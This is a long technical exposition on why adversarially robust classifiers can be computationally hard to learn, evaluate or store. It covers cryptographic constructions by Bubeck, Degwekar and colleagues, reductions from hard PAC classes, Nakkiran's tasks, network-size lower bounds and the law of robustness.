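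### The Blum–Blum–Shub generator

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from truly random bits. In the task Bubeck and colleagues published in November 2018, inputs with label 0 are random strings, and inputs with label 1 come from a generator that Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub described in 1986.

The generator works modulo $N=pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are large primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. A quadratic residue is a number that is a square modulo $N$. Apart from multiples of $p$ or $q$, every residue has four square roots modulo $N$, and exactly one of them is itself a residue. The generator starts from a residue $x_0$ determined by the seed and repeatedly takes the root that is a residue, so $x_i=x_{i+1}^2 \bmod N$. It outputs the parities of $x_1,x_2,\dots$ (1 for odd, 0 for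 even). An input with label 1 consists of the seed followed by these parities.

For example, let $N=7\times11=77$ and $x_0=4$. The square roots of 4 are 2, 9, 68 and 75, and only 9 is a residue. The next numbers are 25, 16 and 4, so the parities are 1, 1, 0, 0. Anyone who knows the factors can easily take roots modulo 7 and modulo 11 and combine them. Without the factors, taking roots modulo $N$ is as hard as factoring $N$.

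The hardness proof relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption. Given the product of two primes but not the primes themselves, an algorithm can quickly recognize numbers that are squares modulo both primes or modulo neither. The assumption is that, for these numbers, no efficient algorithm can do much better than guessing which of the two cases holds.

Suppose an algorithm could predict the parity of $x_1$ from $x_0$. We could then use it to test whether such a number $z$ is a residue by setting $x_0=z^2 \bmod N$. Both $z$ and $N-z$ are roots of $x_0$, and exactly one of them is a residue. Since $N$ is odd, one is even and the other odd, so the predicted parity identifies the residue. For example, if $N=77$ and $z=68$, then $x_0=4$ and $N-z=9$. The correct prediction is "odd", so the residue is 9, not 68.

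The same argument covers the later parities, because we can put $z^2$ at any place in the sequence and compute all the earlier numbers by squaring. By a standard theorem of Andrew Yao, if no efficient algorithm can predict any bit of a string from the bits before it, none can tell the string from random bits.

Training examples do not help, because anyone who knows $N$ can make them without knowing its factors, by choosing the last number of the sequence and squaring back to the first. If a polynomial-time learner beat chance, someone could train it on such examples and use it to break the generator. Every polynomial-time learner therefore has accuracy close to chance for some $N$. Bubeck and colleagues then add the label coordinate, which makes accurate classification trivial but leaves robust classification as hard as before.

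The number of examples needed is not an obstacle. If $N$ has 2,048 bits, there are at most $2^{2048}$ possible tasks. By the sample bound for finite classes, about 142,000 examples would then be enough to identify, with 99% confidence, a classifier with at most 1% robust error.

### How many flipped bits the classifier can correct

Bubeck and colleagues state that their task has an efficient and maximally robust classifier, meaning it withstands perturbations about as large as the inputs themselves. They use Euclidean distance, so flipping $h$ bits moves a string by $\sqrt h$. For strings of $M$ bits, a distance of order $\sqrt M$ therefore corresponds to flipping a constant fraction of the bits.

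A counting argument shows that a robust classifier exists. Suppose $N$ has 2,048 bits and each input has 10,000. The generator has at most $2^{2048}$ outputs, and at most about $2^{4690}$ strings lie within 1,000 bit flips of each. So at most about $2^{6738}$ of the $2^{10000}$ strings lie that close to an output, which means a random string practically never does. A classifier that answers 1 whenever some output lies within 500 flips of its input is therefore robust to 500 flips.

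But this robust classifier is slow because it has to search through all the outputs. The fast classifier reads the seed, uses the factors to recompute the parities, and checks that they match. It isn't robust, because if the adversary flips one bit of the seed, the recomputed parities are unrelated to the ones in the input. As Degwekar and colleagues observed in 2019, the proof therefore doesn't provide a classifier that is both fast and robust.

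The fast classifier can correct $c$ flips by running its check on every string within $c$ flips of the input. For 10,000 bits, that is about 50 million strings when $c=2$ and $3\times10^{33}$ when $c=10$. The search takes polynomial time for each fixed $c$, so an efficient classifier can correct any constant number of flips, but Degwekar and colleagues knew of none that could correct a number growing with $n$. It is a long-standing open question in computational number theory whether the factors still help to recognize the parities if the adversary erases the seed altogether. Degwekar and colleagues also did not know whether the factors help when random noise flips each bit with probability $1/\sqrt n$.

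Degwekar and colleagues also found a simple fix, which is to encode every string with an error-correcting code before adding the label coordinate. The code adds redundancy, so a fast decoder can recover the string even after an adversary has changed some of the bits. The classifier can first decode its input and then check an intact seed, so it withstands flips in a constant fraction of the bits. Since anyone can encode and decode, the hardness proof is unaffected, and Bubeck and colleagues' claim is true of the modified task.

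### Pseudorandom functions and codes

Once a code is in place, the task no longer needs a generator with a trapdoor. Degwekar and colleagues replaced the generator with a construction that requires only a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on average. The existence of one-way functions is the minimal assumption of cryptography, because even secret-key encryption with short keys would imply it.

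Cryptographers can use a one-way function to build a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which assigns one bit to every string $x$. Anyone with the key $k$ can compute it quickly, but without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish $F_k$ from a function whose values are independent coin flips, even if it can query the function at strings of its choice. The usual construction uses a generator that doubles the length of its seed. It applies the generator to $k$, keeps the left or right half of the output according to the first bit of $x$, and repeats this step on the kept half for each remaining bit of $x$.

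In the 1990s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used such functions to construct a task that is hard to learn even without an adversary, in which the classifier must tell pairs $(x,F_k(x))$ from pairs $(x,1-F_k(x))$. Degwekar and colleagues encode each pair and add a label coordinate:

$$D_0:\;(0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,F_k(x))),\qquad D_1:\;(1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,1-F_k(x))).$$

As a small example of how the robust classifier works, let $x$ have three bits, and let $F_k(x)$ be the sum modulo 2 of its first and third bits. The Hamming code turns a four-bit message $abcd$ into seven bits by appending $a+b+d$, $a+c+d$ and $b+c+d$, all modulo 2. Its decoder can correct any single flipped bit.

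For $x=110$ we have $F_k(x)=1$. With label 0, the message is 1101 and the codeword is 1101100. With label 1, the message is 1100 and the codeword is 1100011, so the whole input is 1 1100011. Suppose the adversary resets the label coordinate of this input to 0 and flips the third bit of the codeword, which gives 0 1110011.

The classifier ignores the label coordinate. The message bits 1110 would have the check bits 000, but the input has 011, so the last two checks fail. Only the third message bit appears in both of those checks but not in the first, so the classifier flips it and recovers 1100. This message pairs $x=110$ with the bit 0. Since $F_k(110)=1$, the label is 1.

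A learner could easily solve this small version, because there are only eight strings $x$ and $F_k$ is a parity function. In the real task, $F_k$ is pseudorandom and $x$ is long, so a test string almost never appears in the training data. The code turns $n$ message bits into $m$ bits, where $m$ is proportional to $n$, and corrects up to $m/8$ flipped bits. If the key has 256 bits, about 18,200 examples are enough to choose a good key, but a learner that tried every key would have to test about $10^{77}$ of them.

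Now suppose a fast learner found a classifier that often gave the right answer after the adversary had reset the label coordinate to 0. We could use the learner to tell $F_k$ from a truly random function. Given access to an unknown function $g$, we draw random strings $x$ and random labels $b$, ask for $g(x)$, and make the training examples

$$(b,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\ g(x)+b \bmod 2)).$$

We train the learner on these examples and test its classifier on fresh strings with the label coordinate set to 0. If $g=F_k$, this is the original task, so the classifier beats chance. If $g$ is truly random, its value at a fresh $x$ is a random bit that the learner has never seen. Without that bit, the encoded pair reveals nothing about $b$, so the classifier is right half the time. The difference in success rates would distinguish $F_k$ from a random function, which contradicts its pseudorandomness.

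Robust error counts any alteration that causes a misclassification, even if nobody could find it. Degwekar and colleagues set a higher standard for their hardness results, requiring that one fast attack, fixed before learning starts, reduce every efficiently learned classifier to chance accuracy. An attack that only resets a single bit meets this standard.

With better codes, the robust classifier could withstand flips in almost a quarter of the bits. Degwekar and colleagues also sketch a version that would withstand flips in almost half. With that many flips, several messages may be compatible with the altered codeword, so the decoder returns a short list of them. This version would use a pseudorandom function with $n$ output bits instead of one, which should let the classifier recognize the right message on the list.

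The paper acknowledges that the perturbations contribute little to the difficulty. Predicting $F_k$ is already hard, and the label coordinate only lets a learner avoid predicting it. The learner gains no deeper knowledge of the two distributions. It cannot produce a new example, because that would require the value of $F_k$ at a new string.

### Codewords with hidden sparse checks

A second construction by Degwekar and colleagues avoids this weakness and needs no label coordinate. Each input has $8n$ bits. The inputs with label 0 are all the strings that satisfy $2n$ independent parity checks, each of which requires the bits at a given set of positions to add up to 0 modulo 2. The inputs with label 1 are the same strings with every bit flipped. If a check covers an odd number of positions, flipping every bit changes its sum from 0 to 1, so that check alone is enough to label every unaltered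 input.

Linear algebra makes accurate learning easy. Adding two inputs with label 0 bit by bit modulo 2 gives another input with label 0. Slightly more than $6n$ examples are almost certainly enough to generate all such inputs, so the learner can make new inputs of either label by adding random subsets. Gaussian elimination then finds the checks.

The checks found in this way are fragile. A typical one covers about half of the $8n$ positions, so flipping any one bit has an even chance of changing its sum. For robustness a classifier needs sparse checks, and the task hides some. Let $A$ be a random $n\times8n$ matrix of bits, $S$ a random $n\times n$ matrix, and $E$ an $n\times8n$ matrix in which every row has exactly $t$ ones, where $t$ is an odd number of about $\sqrt n/3$. The $2n$ checks are the rows of

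$$H=\begin{pmatrix}A\\ SA+E\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $E$ is the trapdoor. Each of its rows is also a valid check, because we get it by subtracting rows of $A$ from a row of $SA+E$.

The robust classifier computes all $n$ sparse checks and takes a majority vote. On an unaltered input, every check equals the label. With overwhelming probability, no position belongs to more than $t$ checks, so $\sqrt n$ flips can change at most $t\sqrt n\le n/3$ votes, and the majority stays correct. (Degwekar and colleagues put the threshold at $n$ votes, but $E$ has only $n$ rows, so it should be $n/2$.) For $n=10{,}000$, the inputs have 80,000 bits, each sparse check covers 31 positions, and an adversary with 100 flips can change at most 3,100 of the 10,000 votes.

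The hardness proof uses the learning parity with noise assumption. A codeword of a random linear code is easy to recognize by Gaussian elimination. Under the assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the codeword from a random string after a suitable number of random bit flips. The problem is easy when the share of flipped bits is below about $\log n/n$, and it gets harder as the share grows. The task needs a share of order $1/\sqrt n$, at which the assumption also implies public-key encryption. Assuming hardness only at a constant share would be weaker, but nobody knows how to base public-key encryption on that assumption.

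The adversary flips $t$ random bits, and even a learner that knows $H$ fails. Each row of $SA+E$ is a codeword of a random code with $t$ flipped bits, so by the assumption no efficient learner can distinguish $H$ from a completely random matrix. With a random matrix in place of $H$, the inputs with label 0 are codewords of a random code, and the adversary's flips make them look like random strings. Inputs with label 1 look like random strings with every bit flipped, so they look random too. The same argument proves the security of a public-key encryption scheme that Michael Alekhnovich published in 2003.

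For $n=10{,}000$, this attack flips 31 of the 80,000 bits without using any information about the classifier. A dense check is then correct about half the time, while a sparse check is still correct about 99% of the time.

At this size, however, a learner can find the sparse checks. In each round, it picks a random quarter of the positions and uses Gaussian elimination to rewrite the $2n$ checks so that each one covers exactly one position in that quarter. A sparse check appears in the new list if exactly one of its 31 positions falls in the chosen quarter, which happens with probability about 0.14%. There are 10,000 sparse checks, so each round reveals about 14 of them. The probability shrinks roughly like $(3/4)^t$, where $t$ is the number of positions in a sparse check. When $n$ is a million and inputs have eight million bits, the learner would need about $2\times10^{33}$ rounds to find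 one sparse check by this method. The theorem concerns growth with $n$, and a hard instance has to be large.

A slow classifier could also withstand far more flips than the fast one, up to a constant fraction of the bits. With that much noise, and under a related assumption, no fast robust classifier exists, as the next section discusses.

Degwekar and colleagues give a similar task based on learning with errors, a problem about linear equations modulo a large number $q$, each with a small error. An input has $m$ coordinates between 0 and $q-1$. For label 0 it is a random combination of the rows of a public matrix, and for label 1 it is such a combination with $q/2$ added to every coordinate. The trapdoor is a collection of sets of coordinates. For label 0, the coordinates in each set add up to 0 modulo $q$. If the adversary shifts every coordinate by at most $q/(4m)$, a set's total changes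 by at most $q/4$. For label 1, a set with an odd number of coordinates has a total near $q/2$ instead of 0, so the classifier can tell the labels apart.

This adversary resembles one that slightly changes every pixel of a picture, but the permitted changes are tiny. With $n=500$ unknowns and $q=n^3$, there are about 14,400 coordinates, each with 125 million possible values. The adversary may shift each coordinate by up to about 2,160, which is less than 0.002% of the range.

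Degwekar and colleagues consider these two tasks more natural than the one with the pseudorandom function, because the problem of recognizing noisy codewords arose independently of robust classification. They admit this judgment is subjective.

### Any class that is hard to PAC learn

The constructions so far use particular cryptographic tools, but *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau et al.) shows that any class that is hard to PAC learn can be used to build a class that is easy to learn accurately but hard to learn robustly.

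Let $C$ be a hard class of rules on $n$ bits, and let $k$ be the number of bits the adversary may flip. To turn an example $x$ with label $c(x)$ into an input of the new task, we write each bit of $x$ $2k+1$ times and append the label:

$$\varphi(x)=\underbrace{x_1\cdots x_1}_{2k+1}\ \cdots\ \underbrace{x_n\cdots x_n}_{2k+1}\ c(x).$$

A classifier that copies the last bit has standard error zero. A robust classifier recovers $x$ after any $k$ flips by taking the majority in each block, then applies $c$. A learner with unlimited time needs no more examples to find a suitable $c$ than to learn $C$, whatever $k$ is.

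Suppose a fast algorithm could learn the new task robustly. To learn $C$, we convert our labelled examples with $\varphi$ and run the algorithm to obtain a classifier $h'$. For a fresh $x$, we don't know $c(x)$, the last bit of $\varphi(x)$, so we put any bit in its place and apply $h'$. The resulting point differs from the true $\varphi(x)$ in at most one bit. If $h'$ is robustly correct at $\varphi(x)$, it also labels this point correctly, so the error of our predictions for $C$ is at most the robust error of $h'$. A fast robust learner would therefore give a fast PAC learner for $C$, which we assumed not to exist.

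The true rule of the new task ignores the last bit and takes majorities, so flipping up to $k$ bits of an input that occurs never changes its label. The proof therefore works under both definitions of robust error. If $C$ is still hard to learn when the learner can request labels for strings it chooses, the new task is also hard to learn robustly with such requests.

Repetition is an inefficient code. For $n=100$ and $k=5$, the input has 1,101 bits, and the adversary may flip fewer than 0.5% of them. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest BCH codes, a standard family that would correct five flips with about 140 bits. A code like the one Degwekar and colleagues use would let the adversary flip a constant fraction of the bits.

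If one-way functions exist, so do hard classes, such as the functions $F_k$. Servedio notes that these functions stay hard under the uniform distribution, even for learners that may request labels. Hard classes can also consist of rules that look simple. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies one threshold neuron that repeatedly takes its own earlier outputs as input, and proves that if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can learn such models from inputs and final answers alone. The reduction turns this learning problem into a task that is hard to learn robustly.

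Ordinary neural networks also provide hard learning problems under other assumptions. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that networks with a single hidden layer are hard to learn from slightly noisy data if continuous LWE, the lattice problem from the previous section, is hard. Gourdeau and colleagues' reduction is for bit strings, so it would need some adaptation to apply to networks with real-valued inputs.

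The existence of a hard class is probably a weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions. A class is hard if every fast algorithm fails on some rule and some distribution, whereas a one-way function requires a way to randomly generate problems that are hard on average. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that cryptographic assumptions therefore prove more than a learning lower bound needs, and shows that NP-hardness, which concerns only the worst case, can be enough if the learner has a limited number of examples. Gourdeau and colleagues' reduction uses the same number of examples for both tasks, so limits of this kind also apply to robust learning.

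The weaker assumption also gives a weaker conclusion. If a class is hard only in the worst case, each fast learner may fail only on a very unusual rule, whereas the tasks of Degwekar and colleagues are typically hard.

### Superpolynomial and exponential hardness

Cryptographic assumptions usually rule out only polynomial-time attacks. Under such an assumption, robust learning takes superpolynomial time, which means longer than $n^a$ for every constant $a$. This may still be far shorter than exponential time. For example, when $n=2^{20}$, about a million, the superpolynomial functions $n^{\log_2 n}$ and $2^{\sqrt n}$ equal $2^{400}$ and $2^{1024}$, while $2^n$ equals $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$.

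The 2019 conference version of *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* includes both the statistical query task and the cryptographic one. In its abstract, Bubeck and colleagues claim an exponential separation "in the statistical query model or under a cryptographic assumption". The quadratic residuosity assumption in its usual form gives only a superpolynomial one. A stronger form could not make it fully exponential either, because anyone who can factor $N$ can recognize residues. The number field sieve, a factoring method from around 1990, takes roughly

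$$e^{1.9\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}}$$

steps. For a 2,048-bit $N$ this is about $10^{35}$, compared with $10^{616}$ for $2^{2048}$.

The task with the pseudorandom function can give an exponential bound. A robust learner that runs in time $T$ yields a test that distinguishes $F_k$ from a random function in little more than $T$. If every such test takes time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$, so does robust learning. The bound is also exponential in the input length, because the code lengthens the message only by a constant factor. This assumes much more than the existence of a one-way function. Even a one-way function that takes exponential time to invert may not be enough, because the general construction of $F_k$ lengthens the key and can lose some of the hardness.

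The last column of the table gives the most that each assumption could yield if we strengthened it as far as known algorithms allow.

| Task | Assumption | What the fast robust classifier withstands | Longest learning time it could imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum–Blum–Shub generator | Quadratic residuosity | A constant number of flips; a constant fraction with a code | About $2^{n^{1/3}}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent |
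| Pseudorandom function and code | One-way functions exist | $m/8$ flips in $m$ bits | Exponential in $n$ |
| Hidden sparse checks | Learning parity with noise, share $1/\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt n$ flips in $8n$ bits | Exponential in $\sqrt n$ |
| Lattice version | Learning with errors | $q/4m$ in each of $m$ coordinates | Exponential in $n$ |
| Repeated bits | Some class is hard to PAC learn | $k$ flips in $(2k+1)n+1$ bits | The same as for the class |

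The entry for parity with noise comes from the search for sparse checks, which needs about $(4/3)^t$ rounds, or roughly $e^{0.1\sqrt n}$. If a constant share of the bits were flipped, the best general algorithms that Degwekar and colleagues cite would take much longer, about $2^{n/\log n}$ up to constants in the exponent, but the sparse checks would no longer work as a trapdoor.

A recent result also limits exponential assumptions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of three-part yes-or-no conditions on $n$ variables, takes time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it, and OpenAI announced its own refutation. Inverting a function computed by a circuit with $s$ gates is a 3-SAT problem with about $s$ variables, so inverting a function with circuits of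 size proportional to $n$ cannot take time $2^{cn}$. Functions with larger circuits may still be exponentially hard to invert, and superpolynomial hardness is unaffected. The result has no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

### If factoring became easy

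A fast factoring algorithm would break the quadratic residuosity assumption, which the hardness proof for the Blum–Blum–Shub task relies on. A learner that had $N$ could then factor it and build the classifier. A large quantum computer would also make this possible, because it could run Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, which factors numbers in polynomial time. Adding an error-correcting code wouldn't prevent this, because the code protects the classifier against flipped bits but doesn't hide the factors.

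As far as anyone knows, the other tasks would remain hard even if factoring were fast. Multiplying two large primes would no longer be a one-way function, but the task with the pseudorandom function only requires that some one-way function exist. Nobody has shown that fast factoring would help with learning parity with noise or learning with errors, and the hardness of either problem would imply that a one-way function exists. The reduction from hard PAC classes could work even if there were no one-way functions, as long as some class remained hard to learn. If P equalled NP, all of these separations would fail, but the statistical query bound would still hold because it needs no assumption.

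In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the US post-quantum standards were not affected. A few days earlier, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) had covered a separate set of results. It describes a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices but no improved attack on unstructured ones, the kind that the learning with errors task uses.

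## When the robust classifier itself must be large or slow

The cryptographic tasks have fast robust classifiers that no fast learner can find. For other tasks, no robust classifier is both small and fast, so even someone who knows both distributions exactly could not write one down. The difficulty is then in running or storing the classifier, and better training cannot remove it. Some of these tasks can be solved by a short program that runs for a long time on each input, while others require a large classifier no matter how much computation is available at test time.

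### Rounding before adding

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) starts with a mild case. The label $y$ is −1 or +1, and each of $n$ coordinates independently equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. The adversary may shift every coordinate by up to 1/2. The simple classifiers are linear ones, which take the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. Schmidt and colleagues used a similar task to study how many examples learning requires, but here the distribution is known, so there is nothing to learn.

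Let $n=10{,}000$, and suppose the classifier adds up all the coordinates with equal weights. After multiplication by $y$, each coordinate has mean $0.51-0.49=0.02$, so the sum has mean 200 and a standard deviation of about 100. (Nakkiran's text gives the mean as $0.01n$, but it should be $0.02n$.) The sum has the wrong sign only if it falls more than two standard deviations below its mean, so the standard error is about 2.3%. If each coordinate moves by a random amount between −1/2 and 1/2, the error rises only to about 2.7%, because the shifts mostly cancel. But an adversary can move every coordinate by 1/2 in the wrong direction, which shifts the sum by 5,000. The classifier would then be correct only if the sum had started at least 48 standard deviations above its mean, so the robust error is practically 1.

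Other weights do not help much. The adversary can lower the weighted sum by half the total weight, so the classifier is robustly right only if the coordinates that agree with the label carry more than three quarters of the weight. This happens 51% of the time when one coordinate has all the weight, and 26% of the time when two coordinates share it equally, because both must then agree. Nakkiran's proof implies that every choice of weights has a robust error of at least about 11%, however large $n$ is.

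Rounding each coordinate before adding undoes the attack, as in the task of Schmidt and colleagues. The robust error is then 2.3%, the same as the standard error of the plain sum, and it shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. In this task, robustness requires only 10,000 extra rounding operations at test time.

The example also offers an explanation for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that researchers observe in trained networks. A linear classifier that uses one coordinate has a standard error and a robust error of 49% each. One that uses all 10,000 has a standard error of 2.3% and a robust error of almost 100%. Nakkiran proves that for some constant $\gamma$, every linear classifier with weights 0 and 1 satisfies

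$$\text{robust error}+(\text{standard error})^{\gamma}\;\ge\;1.$$

Tsipras and colleagues argued that a task itself may force such a trade-off. Here the trade-off comes from allowing only linear classifiers, and it disappears with rounding.

### Labels that are expensive to compute

Nakkiran's second task makes the gap exponential. It uses a function $g$ that maps each $n$-bit string $z$ to 0 or 1 and is hard on average, meaning no algorithm of less than exponential size and running time can compute $g(z)$ for random $z$ noticeably better than by guessing. The input is $(\varepsilon g(z),z)$ with $\varepsilon<1/2$, and the label is $g(z)$. Accurate classification is trivial because the first number is nonzero exactly when the label is 1. An adversary that can shift each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can make this number the same for both labels, but rounding the other coordinates still recovers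 $z$. A robust classifier then has to compute $g(z)$ from $z$, which takes exponential resources. With unlimited resources, it can achieve zero robust error.

A counting argument shows that such functions exist without cryptographic assumptions. Let $n=100$, and choose the $2^{100}$ values of $g$ by coin tosses. Any fixed program has probability at most $e^{-2^{51}}$ of being right on more than 50.000003% of the strings. There are few enough programs of up to $10^{15}$ bits, or 125 terabytes, that almost certainly none of them does this well.

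This argument limits the length of the program, not its running time. For almost every $g$, even a program with unlimited running time would be useless unless it were extremely long. A classifier with a table of all $2^{100}$ values would need only one look-up per input. More computation at test time therefore cannot make up for too little storage. Other hard functions have short programs. For example, a short program can go through all functions on $n$ bits in a fixed order until it finds one that no small circuit approximates, and then evaluate that function on $z$. This takes doubly exponential time.

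In the full version of the task, the input consists of pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, each uniformly distributed on its own, so no single coordinate stands out. In the first $n$ pairs, the difference between the two numbers is 0 or $2\varepsilon$, depending on the label. In the other $n$ pairs, the difference is 0 or 1/2, depending on a bit of $z$. The adversary can erase the small differences but not the large ones. Nakkiran concedes that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests that $g$ need only be hard for the classifiers in use, such as neural networks of a certain size.

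Shifts of less than 1/2 cannot change a bit of $z$, but an adversary who flips bits can. Degwekar and colleagues therefore reuse their pseudorandom-function task, with its error-correcting code and label coordinate, but replace $F_k$ with a hard function $g$. Anyone with the key can compute $F_k$ quickly, but $g$ has no key. A slow classifier can still decode the input to recover the string $x$ and then compute $g(x)$, while every fast classifier does little better than chance once the adversary has reset the label coordinate. The task needs no cryptographic assumption, because a random $g$ is hard enough.

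However, whoever generates the examples must also compute $g$. Degwekar and colleagues avoid this problem with a one-way function. Suppose $f$ is one-to-one and one-way. To make an example, we choose a random string $r$, set $x=f(r)$, and let $g(x)$ be one bit of information about $r$ that $f(r)$ hides. This is fast, but a classifier that sees only $x$ must in effect invert $f$. For this task, longer computation at test time does suffice, since a short program can try every $r$. If $r$ has 128 bits, the program may have to evaluate $f$ about $3\times10^{38}$ times for each input.

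The task of telling codewords from codewords with every bit flipped also has no fast robust classifier if the adversary is strong enough. If the code is random and the adversary may flip a tenth of the $8n$ bits, a classifier can still find the right label by comparing its input with all $2^n$ codewords. The sparse checks from the earlier version no longer work, because a check on 31 positions is right only 50.05% of the time when a tenth of the bits are flipped at random.

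To rule out every fast robust classifier, Degwekar and colleagues assume that parity with noise stays hard even with preprocessing. Under this assumption, no algorithm can quickly recognize noisy codewords, even after analyzing the code for unlimited time and storing results of polynomial length. Unlimited training followed by fast classification would be such an algorithm, so the assumption rules it out.

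### Fitting the training set and generalizing from it

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) counts the parameters a neural network needs to be robust. The networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(0,t)$ for a weighted sum $t$. From here on, $d$ is the input dimension and $N$ is the number of training points.

Suppose inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart and the adversary's radius is below $r/2$. Li and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, $O(Nd)$ parameters are enough to classify all $N$ training points robustly. Storing the training set takes $Nd$ numbers, and a classifier that stored it could give each input the label of the nearest training point. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each, so $Nd$ is about 154 million.

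Some training sets can be fitted robustly with far fewer parameters. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) finds that the number needed grows with the ratio of the perturbation radius to the distance between differently labelled points. When this ratio is small, robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary fitting, which needs $\sqrt N$ up to logarithmic factors.

Robustness on fresh inputs can be much more expensive. Yang and colleagues observed in 2020 that in real data sets, differently labelled inputs tend to be much farther apart than the adversary's radius. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of inputs, and $\mathrm{dist}$ is the distance to the nearest point of a set, the sign of

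$$f^*(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,B)-\mathrm{dist}(x,A)}{\mathrm{dist}(x,A)+\mathrm{dist}(x,B)}$$

is then a perfectly robust classifier. They concluded that robustness is not inherently hard to achieve. Li and colleagues reply that a network may need exponentially many parameters to approximate $f^*$, even if a hyperplane separates $A$ from $B$ and a fast algorithm can learn an accurate classifier from about $d$ examples.

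Their proof uses a construction close to Nakkiran's second task, with a grid in place of the bit strings. The first $d-1$ coordinates take $K=\lfloor 1/(2r)\rfloor$ values each, which gives $G=K^{d-1}$ grid points. Each grid point gets an arbitrary label, and the last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below for the other. A threshold at 1/2 on the last coordinate classifies every input correctly. The adversary can move that coordinate to exactly 1/2, so a robust classifier must encode the labels of the grid points.

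There are $2^G$ ways to label the grid. Suppose that for each of them, some network with $M$ parameters is robustly right on at least 90% of the points. Li and colleagues fit all these networks into one larger architecture with $O(M^3)$ parameters. A counting argument then finds a fixed set of $G/2$ grid points to which this architecture can give at least $1.26^G$ different labellings. By Sauer's lemma, its VC dimension is at least $0.05\,G$. The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at most like the square of its number of parameters, up to a logarithm, so $M^6$ must be of order $G$ or larger. The number of parameters is therefore at least about

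$$K^{(d-1)/6}.$$

For $d=784$, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, and $r=0.1$, this is about $10^{91}$. The same argument gives an exponential bound for any kind of model whose VC dimension is polynomial in its number of parameters.

The bound comes from labellings without a pattern, such as those given by a random $g$. More computation at test time doesn't reduce the storage they need, because $b$ bits can specify at most $2^b$ functions. A learner would also have to see a large share of the grid points to learn such a labelling. In the cryptographic tasks, by contrast, a moderate number of examples is enough to identify a small classifier. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) shows that size and data can be linked even without an adversary. For some distributions, any two-layer network that minimizes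 the training loss generalizes poorly unless the number of examples is at least proportional to the width needed to represent the distribution.

Photographs have more structure than arbitrary labels on a grid. A common hypothesis is that they lie near a curved surface, or manifold, of dimension $k$ much smaller than $d$. If the adversary must also stay on the manifold, Li and colleagues show that networks of size $\exp(O(k))$ are enough, up to a factor of $\log d$ in the exponent, and that size $\exp(\Omega(k))$ can be necessary. The lower bound is of order

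$$\left(2r\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}.$$

Estimates of $k$ for MNIST are around 10. With $d=784$ and $r=0.1$, the expression in brackets is above 1 and the lower bound is trivial. With $r=0.01$, the lower bound is about 5,700 parameters, ignoring constants, which is a small network by current standards. The upper bound is extremely large in both cases, so these theorems don't determine how large a robust network for handwritten digits must be.

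### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on model size that is only polynomial but applies to many kinds of model. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$ of a real-valued function $f$, which is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. If the sign of $f$ gives the label and $f(x)=1$, an adversary must move $x$ by at least $1/L$ to change the label.

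Let the labels lie between −1 and 1, and let $\sigma^2$ be the part of their variance that the input does not explain. Suppose that a model with $p$ parameters fits the training data better than this noise level, with a mean squared error of at most $\sigma^2-\eta$. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

$$\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With $p=N$, a number of parameters that is often enough for plain fitting, $L$ must be of order $\sqrt d$. A constant $L$ requires about $Nd$ parameters.

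The theorem has three main assumptions. The model must depend smoothly on its parameters, which may be at most polynomially large. The labels must contain noise, since otherwise a small model might fit them smoothly. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its mean $\mathbb E f$ on nearly all inputs:

$$\Pr\big[|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big]\;\le\;2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

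for a constant $c$. Uniformly distributed points on a sphere and suitably scaled Gaussian vectors have this property, and mixtures of such distributions are also allowed.

The proof idea is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips between −1 and +1 and $f$ must fit them exactly. By isoperimetry, $f$ cannot take both values often. One of them has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, but about half of the training points require it. The probability that a fixed $f$ fits all $N$ points is therefore at most about $e^{-Nd/L^2}$, up to constants in the exponent. A model with $p$ bounded parameters can represent only about $e^p$ essentially different functions, if we ignore logarithms. By a union bound, the probability that any of them fits is at most

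$$e^{\,p-Nd/L^2},$$

which is tiny unless $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt{Nd/p}$.

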